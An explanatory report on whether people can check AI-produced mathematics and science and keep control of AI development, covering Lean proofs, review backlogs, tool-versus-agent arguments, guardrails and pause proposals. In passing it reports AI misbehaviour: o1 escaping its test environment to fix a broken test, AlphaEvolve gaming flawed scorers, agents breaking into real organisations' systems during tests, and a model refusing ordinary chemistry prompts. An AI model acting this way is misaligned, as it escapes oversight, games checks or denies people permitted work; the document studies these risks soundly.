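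The group graded its own work, and its November update shows how uncertain some of the grades were. In August, reality seemed furthest behind the scenario on the speed-up from AI. By November, the group thought reality was five months ahead on that measure. Most of the change came from METR's report, which gave the group a new estimate of something it had previously guessed, though AI development may also have sped up over those three months.

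## Could scientists still understand and check the results?

Scientists can often confirm that an AI result is correct without understanding why, and in mathematics AI already produces results faster than experts can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. A computer has checked the proofs of about 42% of the main results, and the rest have to wait for a specialist to check them.

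AlphaFold already gives biologists predictions they can check, but it doesn't explain how a protein folds. That may not matter to a drug designer who only needs to know where the atoms are. Someone studying why a mutation makes a protein misfold does need that explanation, which a more accurate prediction wouldn't provide.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess players know from AlphaZero's wins that its moves work, but they can't always see why they work. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of the program's knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

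AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, **z**. The team represented a concept as another list, **v**, and looked for one that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it considered and rejected:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \geq \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_t \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here **z**⁺ comes from the chosen line and **z**⁻ from a rejected one. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so the team favoured those with few non-zero entries to keep each concept simple.

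To check whether each candidate concept could be taught, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept applied, then tested it on new ones. The student had to be a version that seldom agreed with the full program before training, and this stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

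Each grandmaster then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn left Black's king so exposed that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without that pawn move.

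All four grandmasters improved, but the study had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the study measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters won more games.

The reported standard error also looks too small. Across 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, but results that vary this much imply at least 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to be pure luck.

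The experiment is decent evidence that the best human players can learn from a superhuman program by studying its examples, but weaker evidence that they understood what they learned. Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what two puzzles for the same concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned a skill that nobody can yet describe.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and the model produced the 722 manuscripts, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

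The 42% figure comes from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. It refers to main results, so it doesn't mean that 42% of the manuscripts are free of errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 more. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the mistake, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Scientific American credited outside experts.

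Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't the error rate, because it covers only what people had found in the first couple of days. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs that weren't checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help other mathematicians judge how often to believe it.

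The writing is another obstacle. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better than slop at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

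### What a Lean proof guarantees

A Lean check is as close to certainty as mathematicians get, but it applies only to the version of the theorem written in Lean. Someone still has to read that version and confirm that it matches what the mathematicians meant. If it doesn't, a model could prove an easier theorem than the one intended, much as AlphaEvolve exploited flawed scorers.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the claim that

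$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of it, which factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that expression equals −1, but *p*(0) is 1. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

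Lean also cannot check whether a result is original. OpenAI had announced ten other results from Astra in August, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that they came with complete Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Where the Navier–Stokes claim stands

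The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it doesn't, and posted a 166-page proof constructing a flow whose speed becomes infinite. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and that leading experts found the proof difficult to read. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

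The Lean code and the paper don't match. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives than the quantity involves. The closest theorem in the code needs five more, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, both the bounds and the arguments for them differ. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the paper still needs ordinary review.

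Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no computer can do for every program. But this limit applies to handling every possible text, so people can still compare one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains that OpenAI's fluid needs an external force designed to make it reach infinite speed. Mathematicians mainly want to know whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed on 20 November that it can. Their 79-page proof depends on a numerical certificate that they haven't released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The two had earlier accused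 OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

Outsiders have even less to examine on the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven. OpenAI says its model has proved part of it, but the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

### A proof its author can't fully explain

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced the same day as his paper with Buckmaster, is the clearest case of a result people may be able to trust before they understand it. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. In his four-page note, he admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense."

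Sutherland and at least three other mathematicians have run the Lean check successfully, Globes reports. This may be what Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* means when it says specialists have certified the proof. The harder step is confirming that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and the newspaper's other article says nobody outside the team had reported doing that. It should still be a much smaller job than reading the proof, because the hypothesis is short.

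If the proof is correct, results that assume the Riemann hypothesis will immediately be proven too. But mathematicians hoping to learn something new about prime numbers will have to wait until someone can explain the argument.

### Review as a queue

Suppose *a* results arrive each week and experts have time to examine *c* of them. After *t* weeks the number waiting is

$$(a - c)\,t$$

If 100 results arrive each week and scientists examine only 60, 2,080 are waiting after a year. A result that joins the end of the queue then will wait about 35 weeks to be examined.

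Lean could shorten the queue a lot. If 42 of the 100 come with a Lean proof, and confirming the formal statement takes a tenth as long as a full review, the week's work falls from 100 reviews to

$$58 + 42 \times 0.1 = 62.2$$

The backlog after a year then equals about 114 full reviews. This only covers checking for correctness, and an expert who wants to understand the 42 results still has to read them.

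The real queue started with 722 manuscripts on one day. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, which would have let reviewers start with the quick cases.

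An unchecked paper is dangerous when other work depends on it, as happened when one sign error invalidated three manuscripts. An AI model makes this more likely, because it can build on hundreds of its own unreviewed results before a person has read the first. A long queue doesn't always matter, since a wrong paper that nobody reads does little harm and experts can ignore results they find uninteresting.

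Checking results takes longer in sciences that need a laboratory. A laboratory that can make and test 60 materials a week would need about 120 years for GNoME's 380,000 candidates, so scientists have to choose which ones to test.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI reviewers can already be useful when their findings are easy to check. Bastounis and colleagues told Astra which lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper worried them and asked it to find discrepancies. In 3 minutes and 24 seconds, it found the mismatch between four derivatives and five and gave the line numbers in the code. A person could then check those lines without trusting Astra's judgement.

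A verdict without reasons is much less useful. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the new manuscripts, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". That could be correct or a false alarm, and an expert would have to read the paper to find out.

In February 2026, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The process included an exchange between its internal model and ChatGPT to verify the proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but that one it had been confident about was wrong.

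Some invented numbers show what an AI reviewer could and couldn't do for the queue. Suppose 10 of the 100 weekly results contain a serious error, and the reviewer catches eight of them but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

People now have to examine only 17 results a week, well within their capacity of 60. But two bad results still pass review each week, or 104 a year. Nobody would know the figure was two unless people also examined results the reviewer had passed. The reviewer might miss far more if it overlooked the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the proofs.

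Experts in this example have time for 43 more reviews a week, and many of those reviews would be best used to check a random sample of the 83 that passed. On average, the experts would catch about one of the two errors and learn how far to trust the AI reviewer. AI reviewing would save experts a lot of time, but they would have to use some of it to check the AI.

### How much do mathematicians trust the results?

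More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI for rushing out its Navier–Stokes result without leaving time for proper writing or citations. The count doesn't show how common this view is among mathematicians, because those who have no objection don't sign. The statement also shows more about the signatories' opinion of OpenAI's conduct than about whether they believe the proof.

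The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with the company, but Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release of the manuscripts began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

Mathematicians seem to trust a result much more when Lean has checked it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, even though Alpöge can't fully explain it. Buzzard found only one Lean proof among the 30 manuscripts he looked at, and he warned that the community would take time to accept OpenAI's results.

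## Could people still control the process?

Narrow tools are probably easier to control than general agents, because their designers can limit what they can output. But companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents, and a general model that operates narrow tools brings back some of the risk. Several AI companies have called for slower development, but the US president has refused to slow it.

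### Superhuman ability as a set of services

Much early writing about superintelligence imagined a single agent that pursued its own goals and rewrote itself to become smarter. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described another route, comprehensive AI services, in which superhuman ability comes from a large collection of services that each do a limited task. Some of these services develop new ones by interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building and testing it, and monitoring it in use.

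Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but only has to turn one text into another. If training rewards efficiency as well as quality, it penalizes any computation that doesn't improve the translation. Aims such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown are mainly useful to a system with long-term goals, so a very capable translator needn't have them.

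His account of recursive improvement is similar:

1. Advances in AI allow people to automate more and more human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore automate more and more of AI research.

AI can help improve AI without modifying itself. AlphaEvolve used Gemini to write a faster kernel, and Google then used that kernel to train later Gemini models, so the improvement came through Google's development process. Drexler thinks basic research on algorithms and training methods could safely move very fast while people focus their oversight on applications.

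That division is hard to maintain for general models, because a better training method directly produces a more capable model, which someone then has to test. During tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of real organisations, so development evidently needs close oversight too.

Drexler's approach allows agents. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he said that in his picture they "are not central, they are products." A service might use an agent for a task with a clear end. The 2019 report acknowledges that this approach reduces the problem of controlling advanced AI but doesn't solve it.

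### Many small models for the price of one

Drexler wrote his report before GPT-2 appeared and has since admitted he had no idea how powerful and general language models could become. In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a general model coordinates specialized systems, and Biomni is one of his examples.

Part of his case is about cost. The computing power *C* needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters *N* multiplied by the amount of training data *D*. Since larger models are best trained on proportionally more data,

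$$C \propto N \times D \propto N^2$$

A model with 500 billion parameters therefore costs as much to train as 100 models with 50 billion, or 10,000 models with 5 billion.

This counts only computing power. By the same rule, each of the 10,000 small models needs a hundredth as much data as the large one, so together they need 100 times as much unless they share it. In biology, where measurements are expensive, the data could run out long before the computing budget. Specialist models also need experts to choose the data and judge the results, though Drexler expects AI to take over some of that work.

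A system built this way gives people more places to intervene. They can test each specialist separately and monitor the requests between models. Developers could also leave dangerous knowledge out of the coordinator's training data and restrict which specialists it can call.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* also identifies new risks. A coordinator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources, and harmless components could be dangerous in combination. The essay's evidence that industry was already adopting this design is weak. Most of it is in a footnote that Claude wrote from another AI's research report, and Drexler warns that nobody had verified the details. The scientific systems of 2026 are better evidence, since many pair a general model with specialist tools.

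### Why tools become agents

In 2011, before Drexler's report, Holden Karnofsky proposed keeping advanced AI as a tool, with Google Maps as his example. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would also do the driving.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick with AI tools rather than agents, partly because waiting for human approval is slow. By Amdahl's law, the speedup from removing that wait depends on its share of the total time.

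In Gwern's example, a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's delay. Removing the supervisor doubles the program's speed, so a firm that keeps one will lose to firms that don't. The table compares this example with two kinds of research. The 20 hours is the usual running time in the Ginkgo protein experiments, and the other research times are invented.

| Process | Time to run | Time for approval | Speed-up without approval |
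|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | half the total | half the total | 2 times |
| A plate of protein-making reactions | 20 hours | 1 hour | 1.05 times |
| A small software experiment | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 7 times |

In a biology laboratory, a scientist can realistically approve every round of experiments. The pressure to remove people from the process is much stronger in AI research, where a loss of control could also do the most damage. Researchers could approve a thousand small experiments at once, but they would check each one less carefully.

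Human approval also stops being useful when the human can't tell good advice from bad. Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. Players once did better than the engines alone by choosing among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has a fixed goal, whereas a scientist who adds nothing to the design of a molecule may still be the right person to decide what the molecule should do.

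Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. Suppose a protein stops working above some unknown temperature, and a biologist wants to locate that temperature to within a fraction ε of the possible range. Tests at random temperatures would take roughly 1/ε attempts. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes only

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

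Reaching an accuracy of one part in a thousand then takes 10 tests instead of about 1,000. Real experiments are noisier and involve many variables, so the gain is usually smaller. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, benefited in a similar way. It reached professional strength by learning from human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Gwern uses a very broad idea of agency that includes a network choosing which part of an image to examine. Linear UCB, the statistical method that chose genes in Gupta and colleagues' tests, would also qualify, though it can only rank genes. AI that chooses its own experiments may well learn faster, but it doesn't need internet access or control of a company's money to do so.

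The commercial argument has held up much better. AI companies now sell agents because customers want work done, and a list of suggestions leaves most of the work to the customer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, adds that developers can't simply decide to make a docile tool, because training on harder problems tends to make a model more persistent in pursuing a goal. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

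That is a serious concern for general models, but it doesn't apply to every AI system. AlphaZero's chess network, for example, could only choose moves, however much it was trained.

### Search inside a tool

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that software meant to be a tool could behave like an agent if its search for solutions were powerful enough. If a programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to find a way to achieve it, the software might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it.

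*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion from a more ordinary starting point. Someone asks a planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the job than the others. The best plan could therefore be to let the AI carry out the work.

A person could still reject such a plan, but only if they understood it. Gwern cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might leave out an important drawback or present the plan in the most attractive way.

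The danger of a search depends largely on what it can produce. Stockfish searches a vast number of chess positions, but it considers only legal moves. A protein-design tool can propose a harmful protein, but not renting more computers. AlphaEvolve searches through programs, which can do almost anything the computer running them allows. That freedom let it cheat by redefining the length of a list.

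Bostrom thought it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which criteria determined its behaviour. That is sensible advice for a system that searches through plans of every kind, but building a tool as limited as AlphaFold as an agent would add a risk for no obvious benefit.

### Scientist AI and limits on autonomy

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a general system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would not be an agent and would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

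Researchers could use the Scientist AI to speed up science, including research on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that an action would cause harm before an agent carried it out. Other software would block the action if that chance was too high.

Gwern's commercial argument applies here too, because a company might earn more from an AI that runs the experiments itself. Laboratory science is the best place to resist that pressure. A Scientist AI could identify the experiment that would best distinguish two theories, and a person could approve it while the previous experiment was still running.

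Answering questions can also change the world. Google Maps only gives directions, but Gwern points out that enough drivers follow them to alter the traffic. Bengio's system could have a similar influence if governments or investors acted on its forecasts. As a guardrail, it would protect people only from agents whose owners had installed it, and it would have to recognise harmful plans from agents that might be more capable than it. The 2025 paper is a proposal, so nobody yet knows whether such a system could match the best agents at science.

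In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that people build powerful AI tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold would be acceptable because it is neither general nor autonomous. He would enforce the rule partly by limiting the computing power used to train and run AI.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three to regulate, because a short program that keeps feeding a model its own results can turn a chatbot into an agent. A rule would have to cover what people do with a model after its release. *Orchestrating Intelligence* argues that limits on computing power become less effective when many specialist models, each needing little computing power, can do the work of one large model. Limits on the largest models would still matter as long as the best models for coordinating the specialists were large.

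### When anyone can operate a specialist tool

Difficult software used to restrict who could do certain kinds of biology. A scientist had to learn RosettaScripts to get much out of Rosetta, but a user of Agent Rosetta can describe the task in English. Biomni's cloning protocols were as good as those of an experienced postdoctoral researcher. Such tools are very useful to a small laboratory without a computing specialist, but they could also help someone who wants to cause harm.

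Drexler thought the question of what advanced AI systems might choose to do was relatively tractable, which shifts attention to what people might choose to do with them. Bostrom similarly argued that a system that only answers questions could give its operator enormous power, even if it worked exactly as intended.

For policy on biological weapons, the important question is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do. A system that explains methods could enable more beginners to attempt something dangerous, while one that improves designs could make a group of experts more dangerous.

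Anthropic assessed this risk in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so its conclusions deserve independent checking.

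Evaluators should also test models together with specialist tools. Biomni's tools nearly tripled its language model's score on very hard biomedical questions. Those questions were not about weapons, but the increase shows that testing a model alone can badly underestimate what it can do with tools.

The developer of a general model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use and reserve some functions for approved researchers. The owners of a specialist tool can check who is using it. These safeguards stop working once someone has downloaded both the model and the tool. That person would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so checks on the supply of dangerous materials remain useful.

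Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate research. In Ostarkov and colleagues' chemistry tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused some prompts about ordinary properties such as solubility. Giving approved scientists wider access would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

### Should AI development slow down?

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, mainly to give institutions and safety research time to catch up. It also worries that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

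A pause by one company would accomplish little. Suppose the leading company is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for *t* months. If the rival continues at its usual speed, the most advanced AI in the world is delayed by only

$$\min(t, L)$$

If a company with a three-month lead pauses for a year, it delays the frontier by three months and loses its lead. If every US company paused for a year while Chinese developers, about six months behind, kept going, the delay would be about six months. The delay could be somewhat longer in practice, because followers learn from the leaders.

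Anthropic says it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, and they would need a way to detect cheating. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses chips that have many other purposes. Governments have built verification systems for weapons treaties, but these took decades.

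In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell the public what is happening inside the companies, but their presence doesn't slow AI development.

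METR's findings in November clarified both the case for slowing down and the difficulty of doing so. If Anthropic's progress really has doubled in speed, safety researchers have less time to study each model. But a company progressing that fast also has more to lose by stopping.

Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. According to the Associated Press, he promised in late September never to "stifle" AI. He and six technology companies then signed an accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

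There are good arguments against slowing down. A delay could postpone useful medicines, and Anthropic itself accepts that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. The risk of them catching up is a strong objection to a pause by one company or country, but a much weaker one to an agreement that all the leading developers can verify. A government that refuses to consider such an agreement makes it harder to negotiate.

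Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that any single breakthrough will transform the world overnight. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he distinguishes four things that people often treat as the same: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them automatically leads to another. An AI that built its own successor would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

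Narayanan's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, and they gained little. The large benefits came about 40 years later, once they had reorganised factories around machines that could be placed anywhere on the floor. He expects organisations to need decades to adapt to AI as well.

Unreliability is another reason for delay. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Two agents can both score 70% on a benchmark, but one that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, while one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task needs constant supervision.

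Narayanan thinks people can and should stay in charge of how organisations use AI. He compares future workers to crane operators, who leave the lifting to a machine but decide where the load goes. He would also oppose letting AI own and run companies, even if it behaved exactly as intended, because he thinks this would harm democracy and human dignity.

This is a convincing reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would put everyone out of work within months, but a weaker reason not to worry about the pace of development. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but the harm from an agent that escapes from a test or a person who misuses a model doesn't depend on such adoption. Narayanan also makes an exception for a sudden change such as recursive improvement. If AI progress becomes self-sustaining, governments may have far less time to agree on how to verify a pause than they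 had for missiles.
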